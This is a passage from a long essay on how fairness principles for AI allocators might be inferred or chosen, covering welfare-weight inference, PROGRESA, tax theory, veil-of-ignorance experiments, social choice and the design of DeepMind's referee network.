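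The quick argument is still partly right, because people affected by a rule can use the formula to predict what they will get and to challenge it. If a network pays Ben twice as much as Cleo in every comparable case, Cleo can ask for a justification even if nobody, including the designers, had one in mind. Young's theorem therefore supports the claim that a theory of fairness can describe a consistent allocator's behaviour, but not the claim that the allocator or anyone else holds that theory.

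### Learning a formula from choices

To learn a formula from real decisions, researchers have to decide what kind of formula to look for. Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the decision maker ranks options by a power mean, possibly with a separate weight for each person. They consider data in which the decision maker scores each option and, more realistically, data that show only which of two options the decision maker preferred.

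The three policies from the discussion of power means leave Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan with 20, 4, 4 and 4 coins (policy A), 10, 6, 6 and 6 (policy B) or 6.5 each (policy C). If a ministry gives everyone equal weight and prefers B to both of the others, its $p$ must lie between about −2.5 and 0.53. Each further well-chosen comparison narrows this range. For example, if the ministry also prefers B to a policy that leaves them with 16, 5, 5 and 5, $p$ must be below about 0.18.

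Inferring the principle is harder when the weights are unknown. Suppose the ministry doesn't care about equality ($p = 1$) but gives Ana a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.25 and splits the rest equally among the others. This ministry would also prefer B to A and C. The same choices could come from a ministry that cares about poorer people or from one that gives Ana less weight. We could tell these apart by watching the ministry decide a case in which Ben is the rich one.

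Pardeshi and colleagues prove how much data such learning requires. The number of comparisons needed grows with $\log d$ if the weights are known and with $d \log d$ if they are not, where $d$ is the number of people. Going from 4 people to 1,000 raises the requirement about fivefold with known weights and more than a thousandfold with unknown weights. If the decision maker picks the wrong option at random with probability $\rho$, the requirement rises by a factor of $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, so an error rate of 25% requires four times as much data.

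Their bound for known weights, without random errors, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned $p$ mispredicts new choices at most

$$16\sqrt{\frac{2(\log_2 d + 1)\log(n+1) + \log(8/\delta)}{n}}$$

more often than the best possible $p$ would, after $n$ comparisons. For four people, bringing this down to 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 2.4 million comparisons. The bound covers the worst possible case, so the real number is probably far smaller. But no ministry has a record of millions of decisions, and the theorem by itself doesn't show that a few hundred would be enough.

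Pardeshi and colleagues also tested an algorithm on data from a US food-donation charity. Earlier work had estimated how 18 people connected with the charity, such as donors, volunteers and staff, valued sending food to each of several hundred organisations. The researchers chose a value of $p$ and random weights, generated noisy decisions from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the value and weights. It did better with more data and less noise. In the test with pairwise choices, its estimates of $p$ varied more when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62, perhaps because changes in $p$ affect predictions less when $p$ is negative. This is a drawback because planners who care a lot about equality have a negative $p$.

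This shows that the algorithm can find a power mean when there is one to find. The test didn't use the charity's actual decisions, so we don't know whether a power mean describes them. Pardeshi and colleagues say that restricting the search to power means reduces the ethical risk of a wrong model, since these functions follow from reasonable axioms. But the restriction can also hide the fact that a model is wrong. If a libertarian referee paid people for what they contributed, the algorithm would still return some value of $p$, and we might take the referee for a somewhat inconsistent egalitarian.

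### What a Mexican welfare programme valued

In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) applied a different method to real decisions. They studied PROGRESA, a programme that began in 1997 and paid poor Mexican households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about \$20. Within each poor community, officials ranked households by a poverty score to decide who was eligible.

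A high rank can mean two things. The programme may value a household more, or the household may benefit more from the money. Suppose officials rank Ben's household level with Ana's, but a grant does three times as much good for Ben's. If the officials knew this, they must have given Ben's household only a third of the weight. The researchers write the value of helping household $i$ as

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\Big(\sum_j \beta_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + \alpha\Big),$$

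where $w(x_i)$ is the welfare weight on a household with characteristics $x_i$, $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the effect of the grant on outcome $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight on that outcome, and $\alpha$ is the value of giving the grant whatever its effects.

The researchers estimated the programme's effects from an experiment in which the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join early. They then searched for the weights that best explained how the score ranked 7,767 households. This method requires something that affects how much a household benefits but not how much officials value the household. Otherwise, a preference for the highest-ranked households could explain any ranking. The researchers assumed that the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, met this requirement.

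Being indigenous raised a household's priority by about as much as having five extra members, but indigenous households also gained much more from the grants. Once the researchers accounted for this, the implied welfare weight on indigenous households was about 17% lower than on otherwise similar ones. If officials had given every household equal weight, the estimated effect of indigenous status on priority would have more than tripled.

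The 17% figure depends on the model. The weight on indigenous households became positive when the researchers measured consumption gains in pesos instead of percentages. It was also positive, though barely distinguishable from zero, when they used only households' eligibility instead of the full ranking. The safer conclusion is that the programme favoured indigenous households much less than its ranking suggests.

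The same method can show what a policy would look like under different values. A programme designed only to raise consumption would have given indigenous households far more priority, while one designed only to raise school attendance would have favoured richer and smaller households. Björkegren and colleagues hope such comparisons will lead people to argue about which effects and households matter, instead of arguing about eligibility rules.

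### Weights implied by taxes

Economists including François Bourguignon, Amedeo Spadaro and Nathaniel Hendren have inferred welfare weights from existing taxes. This approach, known as the inverse optimum, assumes that a government has already chosen the best taxes by its own standard, and then works backwards to the standard. With the Saez formula, this takes one line of algebra:

$$G(z) = 1 - a(z)\,e(z)\,\frac{\tau(z)}{1-\tau(z)}.$$

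Suppose the income distribution gives $a = 2$ and the marginal tax rate $\tau$ is 50%. If the elasticity $e$ is 0.1, the government gives people who earn more than $z$ 80% of the average weight. If $e$ is 0.5, it gives them no weight. If $e$ is 0.6, their weight is −20% of the average, which means the government would count a loss to high earners as good in itself.

A negative weight more likely means that the government misjudged how people would respond, or that lobbyists shaped the tax code, than that the government acted out of spite. Estimates of $e$ can also be badly wrong. In the AI Economist's simulated economy, the standard estimate was less than a third of the value that worked best, and the two would have implied very different welfare weights for the same taxes.

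### Values and mistakes

All these methods depend on an assumption about how well the decision makers understood the effects of their choices. Suppose a ministry wants only to maximize total income. It wrongly believes that under policy A Ana would work less and end up with 12 coins instead of 20. It therefore expects A to produce 24 coins, B 28 and C 26, and it picks B. A researcher who knows the true outcomes will conclude that the ministry gave up 4 coins for equality, and will estimate a $p$ between −2.5 and 0.53, although the correct value is 1.

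More data won't fix this if the ministry keeps making the same mistake. The noise models that Pardeshi and colleagues use allow for random errors, including errors that are more common when two options are nearly equal. Random errors tend to average out, but a false belief about how rich people respond to taxes pushes every decision in the same direction, so in the past decisions it looks the same as a value the ministry holds.

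Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this point in general terms. They treat behaviour as the result of what someone wants and how they act on it, and many different combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. A ministry that always picks B may be perfectly rational and want B. It may be perfectly irrational, always doing the opposite of what it wants, and want to avoid B. Or it may want nothing and follow habit. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation in such cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here, because absurd combinations like these can be about as simple as the true one. To choose between them, we need assumptions that we can't get from the behaviour itself.

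A defender can reply that we make such assumptions about each other all the time and mostly get them right. We can also read ministries' documents, ask officials what they expected, and look up what experts believed at the time. This is a good reply to the more extreme possibilities, such as ministries doing the opposite of what they want, but ordinary mistakes remain a problem. The PROGRESA experiment measured the effects of the grants only after the programme had started, so the people who designed the score couldn't have used its results. They may have given indigenous households a low implied weight because they didn't know how much those households would gain.

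Björkegren and colleagues accept that, for this reason, the implied values may differ from policymakers' real ones. They suggest showing policymakers these implied values and letting them change the policy if it doesn't reflect what they meant. That seems sensible, but the policymakers then have to say what they do value, which is close to choosing the objective openly.

### Rankings that go round in a circle

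Officials may also care about things that no measure of well-being captures, such as whether someone earned their money. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2016) proposes that the planner set welfare weights directly, using whatever facts seem relevant to fairness, instead of deriving them from one overall formula. The planner then judges small reforms by adding up the weighted gains and losses. A tax system is optimal if this sum is not positive for any small reform that leaves the budget unchanged.

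This flexibility has a cost. Suppose a planner gives a coin for Ana a weight of 1.5, and a coin for Ben a weight of 2 when he earns 6 coins and 1 when he earns 10. Suppose too that each extra coin Ben earns costs him a coin's worth of free time. He is then equally well off earning 6 or 10, as long as he pays the same tax. The planner could make four reforms in a row:

1. Ben earns 10. The planner raises his tax by a coin and gives it to Ana, for a weighted gain of 0.5.
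2. The planner adjusts the tax schedule so that Ben cuts his earnings to 6 but pays the same tax. Nobody is better or worse off.
3. Ben's coins now have a weight of 2. The planner takes the coin back from Ana and cuts Ben's tax, for another gain of 0.5.
4. The planner adjusts the schedule so that Ben earns 10 again. Nobody is better or worse off.

The two changes restore the original policy, but by the planner's own weights each change was an improvement. The weights therefore imply that the original policy is better than itself. Moving a hundredth of a coin each time would lead to the same contradiction.

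The trouble comes from tying Ben's weight to his earnings, which can change while his well-being stays the same. If his weight depended only on his well-being, the changes in his working hours couldn't have affected it. Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proves that the problem is general. Judgements about small reforms imply judgements about large ones, and the implied judgements are inconsistent whenever the weights lack a utilitarian structure. Roughly, weights have this structure if a planner would use them when maximising a sum of terms, each depending on one person's well-being.

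Researchers who study taxes usually infer a weight for each level of income, as in the example. A learned allocator that used such weights to improve the tax system step by step might keep changing it without ever reaching a final version. Power means avoid this problem because they give every outcome a single score, but they leave out the concerns about what people deserve that Saez and Stantcheva wanted to include.

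A government can still use Saez and Stantcheva's approach to judge whether a particular small reform is an improvement by its current weights, and many policy questions are of that kind. Sher argues that broader ethical values generally require a more substantial change to the theory than a new set of weights. He doesn't recommend ignoring who earned what, and it would be odd to do so just because the weights lead to circular rankings.

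### Decisions that were unjust

Even if researchers inferred the officials' values perfectly, and those values were consistent, the officials might have been unfair. If they spent decades giving less to people like Dan, an allocator that learned from their decisions would give Dan less too, and its designers could truthfully say they had added no principle of their own.

The bias may also be hard to see in the result. Björkegren and colleagues discuss a case in which a policy is racially biased but the analyst leaves race out of the model. Because income is correlated with race, the policy may then appear to favour people at a certain income level, which a reader could mistake for an ordinary view about poverty. The researchers therefore recommend including characteristics people worry about as well as those they think should count.

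The best reply is that inference can expose injustice as well as repeat it. Without the PROGRESA study, someone looking at the ranking would probably have thought the programme gave indigenous households special treatment. An auditor who finds an unexpectedly low weight can flag it. But the auditor needs a standard for judging the weight too low, and past decisions can't provide one.

Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 and compared their views with the programme. The residents' typical answers implied weighting indigenous households about 6% more than others. The comparison is useful, but it replaces the officials' judgement with the residents', and a majority can be as unfair to a minority in a survey as in a vote.

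A defender could point out that philosophers also rely on judgements about cases. Rawls thought we should adjust our principles and our considered judgements until they agree. But his method lets us throw out a judgement when we find that it rested on prejudice, while an algorithm that finds the best fit to past decisions uses even the unjust ones as evidence of what is just. Researchers can remove unjust decisions from the data first, but they need a view about justice to identify them.

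When the Mexican government expanded PROGRESA in 2003, it changed the poverty score, and the implied weight on indigenous households rose from about 17% below that on other households to about 6% above. Someone would have to decide which of the two scores an AI system trained on the programme's history should learn from.

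## The view that a fair procedure should choose the principle

People who disagree about how to treat indigenous households will also disagree about which of PROGRESA's two poverty scores an AI system should learn from. Iason Gabriel (2020) argues more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, that a system can learn values from an expert's conduct or from large records of behaviour, but somebody still has to decide who counts as an expert and whose behaviour to include.

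Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks that trying to work out which moral theory is true and build it into an AI system would fail for two reasons. First, each of the main Western theories either has very counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too many cases open, so none is likely to be the whole truth. Second, someone who did find the true theory probably couldn't convince everyone else, because reasonable people still disagree about value after hearing the same evidence and arguments. Building one theory into a powerful system would then impose it on everyone who reasonably rejects it.

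Gabriel concludes that designers should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements. Ana and Ben may never agree about what Ben deserves, but they might agree on a fair way to decide what the referee does. Designers would then have to defend the procedure but wouldn't need their own theory of how to divide the fund.

Gabriel developed the idea in a 2025 paper with G. Keeling. Its subtitle describes AI alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values) as "the fair treatment of claims". They warn that aligning a system with a given moral scheme may amount to "unjust value imposition or even domination" (quoted in Steingrüber and Baum, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, 2025).

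### Three routes to a shared principle

People may already agree on some principles, though for different reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think human life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, leave many questions open. Rights to food, housing and education would give designers more guidance, but fewer people accept them. In the investment game, Ana and Ben might likewise agree that the referee mustn't touch the coins players kept, but that agreement wouldn't settle how to divide the fund.

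Existing AI guidelines also agree less than they seem to. Gabriel cites a 2019 comparison of 84 of them, which found convergence on five principles, including "justice and fairness". But some people think fairness requires only an unbiased process, while others think it also covers who gets the benefits. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and several regions, including Africa and Central Asia, were underrepresented. Gabriel thinks talk of a consensus may be premature.

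Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. A strong version of that second principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. If the principle applied globally, a system would have to help the world's poorest people to count as aligned.

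Designers could also use social choice theory to combine the views people actually hold. Gabriel doubts that a system should continuously add up everyone's preferences. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and someone who has always had little may have learned to ask for little. Kenneth Arrow and later theorists proved that every method of turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking violates some condition that seems mild. Gabriel is more hopeful about public discussion followed by a vote on general principles, because people's endorsement can make a principle binding on them.

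However people choose a principle, designers still have to turn it into something a system can learn. Gabriel expects this to be easier for theories based on maximising something than for theories of rights, because reinforcement learning also works by maximising. People might choose the principle that nobody gets back less than they put in, and then find that the trained system follows it only approximately.

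### What the veil leaves open

Suppose four people have to choose between policies A (20, 4, 4 and 4 coins), B (10, 6, 6 and 6) and C (6.5 each) before they know who will get which income. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, review what theorists expected people to do in such cases. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the policy with the highest average income, which is A. Rawls thought they would choose the policy that gives the worst-off person the most, which is C. In experiments from the 1980s, Frohlich and colleagues found support for a mixture, in which people maximise the total but guarantee everyone a minimum. If the minimum were 5 coins, people following this principle would choose B.

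The veil therefore doesn't settle the value of $p$ in a power mean. Suppose someone has an equal chance of each position and values $x$ coins at $u(x) = x^p/p$, or at $\log x$ when $p = 0$. For any other $p$, their expected utility is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i^{\,p}}{p},$$

which ranks policies in the same order as the power mean with that $p$. But $p$ now describes an attitude to risk. It is 1 for someone who doesn't mind risk and lower for more cautious people. A group that enjoys gambling would choose policy A, and a very cautious group would choose policy C. It isn't obvious why the incomes of the poorest should depend on how much people like to gamble.

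### What people chose behind the veil

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, recruited 2,508 UK residents for five online experiments. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group of four, and the researchers randomly assigned each player a field with many trees or few. The participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that could help with the harvest. The assistant would either collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or collect trees for the players who were "most disadvantaged". Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose. The other three players were computer programs, but the researchers told participants that these players were people in every experiment except the fourth.

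| Study | What was different | Recruited | Analysed | Odds ratio for helping the worst off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, no live play | 239 | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Live game with an avatar | 891 | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | 196 | No reliable difference |

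The odds ratio compares people who didn't know their field with people who did. If half of those who knew their field had chosen to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of the others did so.

Weidinger and colleagues say that a majority of participants behind the veil chose to help the worst off. In DeepMind's announcement, *How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee (2023) describe a chart in which this share is almost 75%, compared with almost 25% among people who knew their field. But they also describe the second bar as about half as tall as the first, so the size of the gap is unclear. They say the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, but Weidinger and colleagues report no reliable difference in the fifth.

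That exception matters because people in the fifth study saw charts of the same outcomes, without the words that described the principles. The researchers suggest that people need a verbal description to reason well about a moral principle. Or the phrase "most disadvantaged" may sound like a request for help. The small sample may also have contributed, although the first and fourth studies were about the same size and did find a difference. If either of the first two explanations is right, whoever words the options can influence which one people choose.

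#### The reasons people gave

After the harvest, the researchers asked participants why they had chosen their principle. In every study but the fourth, people behind the veil were more likely than the others to mention fairness or equality. One wrote that, without knowing which field they would get, they "might as well make it more fair for everyone". In the first study, by a standard statistical measure, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk explained 6.5% and political views at most 2.5%.

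Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness rather than fear getting a bad field. But participants explained their choices only after making them and seeing the result. People who have just chosen to help the worst off would naturally cite fairness, so citing it would predict that choice well even if caution had caused it. In the fourth study, people behind the veil still favoured the worst off even though they knew no other humans were playing, as we would expect if some of them were protecting themselves.

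#### Whether the choice lasted

The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people who had benefited from their first choice but would now lose by repeating it. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice knowing their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%, respectively. People who had chosen behind the veil were also more likely to keep their principle in the first and third studies, but the fourth and fifth showed no reliable difference.

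The gap between 66% and 30% doesn't show that the veil made anyone more committed. People who knew they had a sparse field could choose to help the worst off for their own benefit, so it isn't surprising that many of them changed their minds once they had a dense one. Nobody behind the veil could have had quite that motive. The veil may only have prevented self-interested choices, which would still be useful to a designer who wants a principle that people won't soon abandon. But about a third of the people who chose behind the veil to help the worst off later abandoned that principle, even though the second round was hypothetical and no money depended on it.

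#### What the experiments leave out

We can learn little about the investment game from the experiments, because neither principle depends on what anyone contributed. The players' fields differed by luck, and participants never had to decide whether someone who gave everything should get more than someone who gave nothing. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing more principles, including equal benefits for everyone and mixtures with a guaranteed minimum. They told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that how to choose values through a fair and inclusive process was "still left open". They also said they would like to see the experiment repeated in more regions and with other uses of AI.

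The veil in these experiments also hid less than the one Gabriel describes, because participants didn't know their field but did know their own moral beliefs. A veil can also hide too much. *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter on justice, accepts the criticism that the veil by itself leads us to ignore the real world too much, but defends it as a way to notice how our own concerns bias us.

### Who counts, and how

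Each participant chose alone, and not everyone behind the veil chose the same principle. A society that used the veil would still need a rule for combining people's choices. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (not the Baum who wrote with Steingrüber) argued in a 2020 paper, *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, that anyone who wants a system to follow society's values must first make three decisions. He sets them out again in a later paper, Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*:

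- standing: whose values count;
- measurement: how to find out what those values are;
- aggregation: how to combine them.

Each of these is a moral choice. Political theorists disagree about whether standing belongs to everyone who has to obey a decision or everyone it affects. A tax on Ana's business might affect suppliers abroad who never pay it. Designers can measure values by asking people, watching what they do, or estimating what they would think with more time and information. They can give everyone an equal say or give more weight to people who feel strongly.

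The choice of aggregation rule alone can determine what the four players get. Among the three policies, majority voting selects C, the arithmetic mean selects A, and the geometric mean selects B. In this case, choosing one of these procedures as the fair one also means choosing how equal the incomes will be.

The players can't solve the problem by voting on the procedure, because they would first have to decide who may vote and how to count the votes. Baum calls this circular reasoning, and Mahendra Prasad calls it the "democratic imposition problem". Gabriel acknowledges "the prospect of regress" when he discusses how people might vote on principles for AI.

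The veil doesn't avoid the regress either, because someone has to decide what it hides. If it hides only the players' endowments, those who know they are hard-working may favour paying people for what they contribute. If it also hides how hard-working they are, they may prefer something closer to equal shares. Whether it should hide this depends partly on whether a capacity for hard work is a matter of luck, and supporters of the rival rules already disagree about luck.

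#### Choosing a procedure for its result

When several procedures are defensible, a designer can work out which one gives the result they want and then defend that procedure on principle. For example, a ministry that wants policy C can argue for majority voting, and one that wants policy A can argue for counting every coin equally. Baum warns that designers could use such a procedure to make a biased system look legitimate, as authoritarian governments do with sham elections.

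Other people can manipulate the result after the designers have settled the rules. They might stop their opponents from taking part, or use propaganda to change what people value. In Baum's most extreme case, a system follows the values of everyone alive, which gives people a reason to kill those who disagree with them. Past violence also affects the result, because the genocide of Indigenous peoples left fewer people alive who share their values. If AI programs ever gain standing, their owners could copy them to win more votes, much as Ana could collect more of the fund by splitting her coins across six accounts.

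These are mostly warnings about the future, since Baum notes that the few AI systems of this kind are mainly for research. He also counts teaching ethics as manipulation, because it changes people's values, though he thinks such teaching is usually good. So designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and they can't take it from the same collective values that people may be manipulating. He suggests, among other options, a system that mainly maximises total well-being but follows people's wishes where this would reduce the total only slightly. That would rule out some terrible results, but the designers would again be choosing a theory of distribution, in this case one that considers only the total and not who gets it.

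### The political objections

Sætra and colleagues, who criticised Democratic AI for reducing democracy to majority rule, also doubt that politics should always aim at agreement. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who sees politics as a struggle over power in which some conflicts cannot or should not be reconciled. On this view, Ana and Ben may have opposed interests, and a procedure that produces a "shared" principle could hide that one of them lost. Sætra and colleagues fear that the companies with the data, computing power and expertise will gain control. They also say that opening policy code to public participation would be hollow democratisation unless it is linked to something like public deliberation, so publishing a planner's objective would probably not satisfy them.

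N. Schuster and D. Kilov raise another political objection in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025). According to Steingrüber and Baum, they argue that none of the current proposals for democratic alignment uses a genuinely democratic procedure. The proposals they discuss include training systems on many people's moral judgements or ratings, and giving a system a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a system, not for choosing the values. Either experts or the public could write the list of principles, for example. This reply defends the idea of democratic alignment, but it also means that developers can't call a system democratic just because they trained it on many people's opinions.

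Steingrüber and Baum then ask what would justify letting the public decide instead of experts. One possible answer is that large groups make better decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and 98% of the time in a group of 101. But voters influence one another, so their judgments aren't independent. And if each had only a 40% chance, the larger group would almost always be wrong. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, so people who turn to voting because they doubt that there is a correct payout for Ben can't rely on it.

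Steingrüber and Baum find an argument from coercion more promising. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its designers have restricted what the user can do, and they need to justify this to the user. The argument is weak when the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, so experts might avoid coercing anyone by making sure that people can choose among different systems. This wouldn't work for taxes, because Ana can't choose another tax office. The case for democratic control is therefore stronger for a system that redistributes income than for most chatbots.

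Steingrüber and Baum worry that democratic control may not be enough, because the principles everyone can accept may be too minimal to regulate a system, and adding more would again impose values on people who reject them. They also point out that even a free and equal vote rests on moral assumptions that some people may reasonably reject. They don't think these problems are fatal, and suggest that some uses of AI may need both expert judgement and public participation.

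### Acceptable without being neutral

A defender of fair procedures can admit that every procedure rests on moral assumptions, as the regress shows, but reply that some assumptions are less controversial than others. Ana and Ben may never agree on whether he should get 6.4 or 8.8 coins, yet both may accept that each player should have one vote. In practice, they can stop arguing about procedures when nobody affected seriously objects to the next rule. Someone who picks a theory of fairness directly also has to explain why they should be the one to choose.

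*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a fair procedure for answering controversial political questions. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, then choose the answer with the highest approval rate that is equal across all sides. An answer approved by 50% of each side would beat one approved by 80% of one side and 30% of the other. Stray justifies this on the grounds that people have equal dignity, not that their views are equally good. But someone still has to decide what the sides are and which are significant enough to include. For example, most people would not want every answer about the shape of the Earth to satisfy those who think it is flat.

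Satisfying everyone is harder when dividing money than when answering a question, because an answer can present two opinions but the referee can't pay the same coin to both Ana and Ben. At most, both could approve of how the group chose the rule while one of them dislikes the result. That approval is still valuable because a player who accepts the procedure has a reason to put up with losing.

That reason may not be enough for someone who expects to lose every time. If Dan is the only poor player in his group, he might accept majority voting in general but not as a way to divide the fund. Designers would therefore need to ask the likely losers whether they accept the procedure, not just report that most people do.

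Wide acceptance is not enough to make a procedure just. Gabriel wants a procedure to include everyone willing to cooperate and to produce lasting principles, but also to allow that most people may be wrong. Past societies accepted practices that we now regard as seriously unjust.

### Hedging across theories of fairness

Designers could avoid both picking one theory and holding a vote by hedging between theories. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend, called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". The designers assign each theory $T_i$ a credence $C(T_i)$, which is how likely they think it is to be right, and then choose the option $a$ with the highest value of

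$$\sum_i C(T_i)\,V_i(a),$$

where $V_i(a)$ is how good that option is according to theory $T_i$.

Suppose the designers have 60% credence in libertarianism and 40% in liberal egalitarianism, and must choose between the two corresponding rules. If adopting the wrong rule is a loss of 1 according to either theory, the libertarian rule has an expected loss of 0.4 and the liberal egalitarian rule 0.6, so they choose the libertarian rule. But if liberal egalitarians consider adopting the wrong rule twice as serious as libertarians do, the libertarian rule's expected loss rises to 0.8, and the designers choose the other one. Neither theory includes a way to compare its losses with the other's. Someone could also reject the calculation and say that the designers should just follow the theory they find more credible.

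People will also disagree about the credences. Gabriel points out that anyone who uses such a method still has to justify the result to people who reasonably hold different credences. The designers could average everyone's credences, but they would have to decide whose to include and how much weight to give each. Steingrüber and Baum add that the result is only as well justified as the hedging rule, and that defenders of democracy could argue that this is the wrong kind of justification. For example, Ana might accept every step of the calculation but still object that no one consulted her.

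## What is decided before anyone votes

A vote would answer Ana's complaint that nobody consulted her. But people dividing money can't reach a stable result by majority vote unless someone first limits the options, and those limits can favour some divisions over others.

When the four players voted directly on how to split the fund, their votes could go in a circle, with each proposal losing to another. This can happen with just three selfish voters. If they have 12 coins to divide, a proposal of (6, 6, 0), which gives 6 coins each to the first two voters, loses to (8, 0, 4), because the first and third voters both gain. That proposal loses to (0, 5, 7), because the second and third voters gain, and (0, 5, 7) loses to the original (6, 6, 0), because the first and second voters gain.

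Every other division can also be outvoted, because at least one voter gets some coins and the other two can vote together to split those coins between themselves. The result therefore depends on the order of the votes and on who decides when to stop. If a chairperson holds a vote between two of these three divisions and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third wins.

### Arrow's theorem and restricted options

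Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, every voter ranks them, and we want a method that turns those rankings into a ranking for the group. We might ask that the method:

- works whatever rankings the voters have;
- ranks X above Y if every voter does;
- ranks X and Y using only the voters' views on those two, so that a third option makes no difference;
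- gives no single voter the power to decide every comparison;
- never ranks options in a circle.

No method meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options fails only one, because its results can form a cycle. The theorem covers only methods that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to a planner who adds up coins or takes a power mean. But that planner has to decide how much a coin for one person counts against a coin for another.

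Arrow's result also concerns the worst case. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review research on training voting rules and other mechanisms instead of deriving them from axioms. They point out that failures may be rare or common depending on which rankings people actually have.

Limiting the options can remove the cycles. Suppose the three voters' investments earned 7, 3 and 2 of the 12 coins, and they may vote only on mixtures of equal and proportional sharing. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of the coins they share equally, a voter whose investment earned $x$ coins gets $4\alpha + (1-\alpha)x$. The first voter wants $\alpha$ as low as possible, and the other two want it as high as possible. Equal sharing therefore beats every other mixture by two votes to one, and no cycle can form. The economist Duncan Black proved more generally in 1948 that if the options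 lie along a line, and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's favourite, then the middle voter's favourite can't lose.

Suppose the organiser had instead offered mixtures of proportional sharing and giving all 12 coins to the biggest investor. The same selfish voters would have chosen proportional sharing, again by two votes to one. Neither vote has a cycle, but the organiser determined the result as much as the voters did. To decide which divisions to leave out, an organiser needs some view of which are unreasonable, and that is part of what a theory of fairness provides.

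According to Tacchetti and colleagues, a ranked voting system that prevents strategic voting may need to have undesirable properties such as dictatorship, preference cycles or restricted options. DeepMind's 2022 system restricted the options in several ways, some more obviously connected with fairness than others.

### What the network could take into account

The referee network's only inputs were the players' endowments and contributions in the current round, and the ratios between them. It therefore could not pay a player more for needing the money or for having been generous in earlier rounds.

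The game did not account for players' needs. Players received a small cash bonus for their coins, and the network had no information about their lives. Koster and colleagues also made each coin worth more cash in groups with smaller endowments, to keep the average stakes about the same across groups. This was sensible experimental design, but it meant that no referee had to consider whether a rich group owed anything to a poor one.

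Players could remember earlier rounds, but the researchers deliberately withheld that history from the network. Suppose Cleo gives all 4 of her coins in each of nine rounds while Ben gives nothing, and in the tenth round each gives 2. The network would have to pay them the same in that round. This underpays Cleo if people build up a claim by contributing over time, but not if each round should be a fresh start.

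Koster and colleagues say the lack of memory made the learned rule simple enough to plot and study, and stopped the network from tracking individuals. They add that the network therefore "applies a general standard to everyone", regardless of their identity or history. This last argument is reasonable, but it concerns fairness, and the researchers had decided the question before training began.

### Symmetry and the duty to pay out everything

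A player's seat did not affect their payout because Koster and colleagues built the network as a graph network, which represents each player as a point connected to all the others and applies the same calculation at every point. If two players swap seats, their payouts swap too. This rules out a policy such as never paying Player 2.

The last step turned the network's four raw scores, $z_1$ to $z_4$, into payouts:

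$$y_i = rC \times \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

(The $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant, not an endowment.) The fractions are always positive and sum to 1, so the referee pays out the whole fund and can't save money for a later round or destroy some as a punishment. It can make Dan's share arbitrarily small, but not zero.

In some rounds, these two requirements completely determine the payouts. If all four players start with 10 coins and each gives 5, the fund is 32, and the network must pay each player 8. If the players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and the three poorer players give the same amount, training determines only one number, Ana's share of the fund.

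Few people would object to symmetry. Paying out everything is more debatable, because a community might want to keep a reserve, and a referee who can't withhold money can't punish a group in which everyone gives too little. Both requirements still allow many rules, including the strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian ones, except where those rules would pay someone exactly zero.

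### One rich player, three poor ones and a screen

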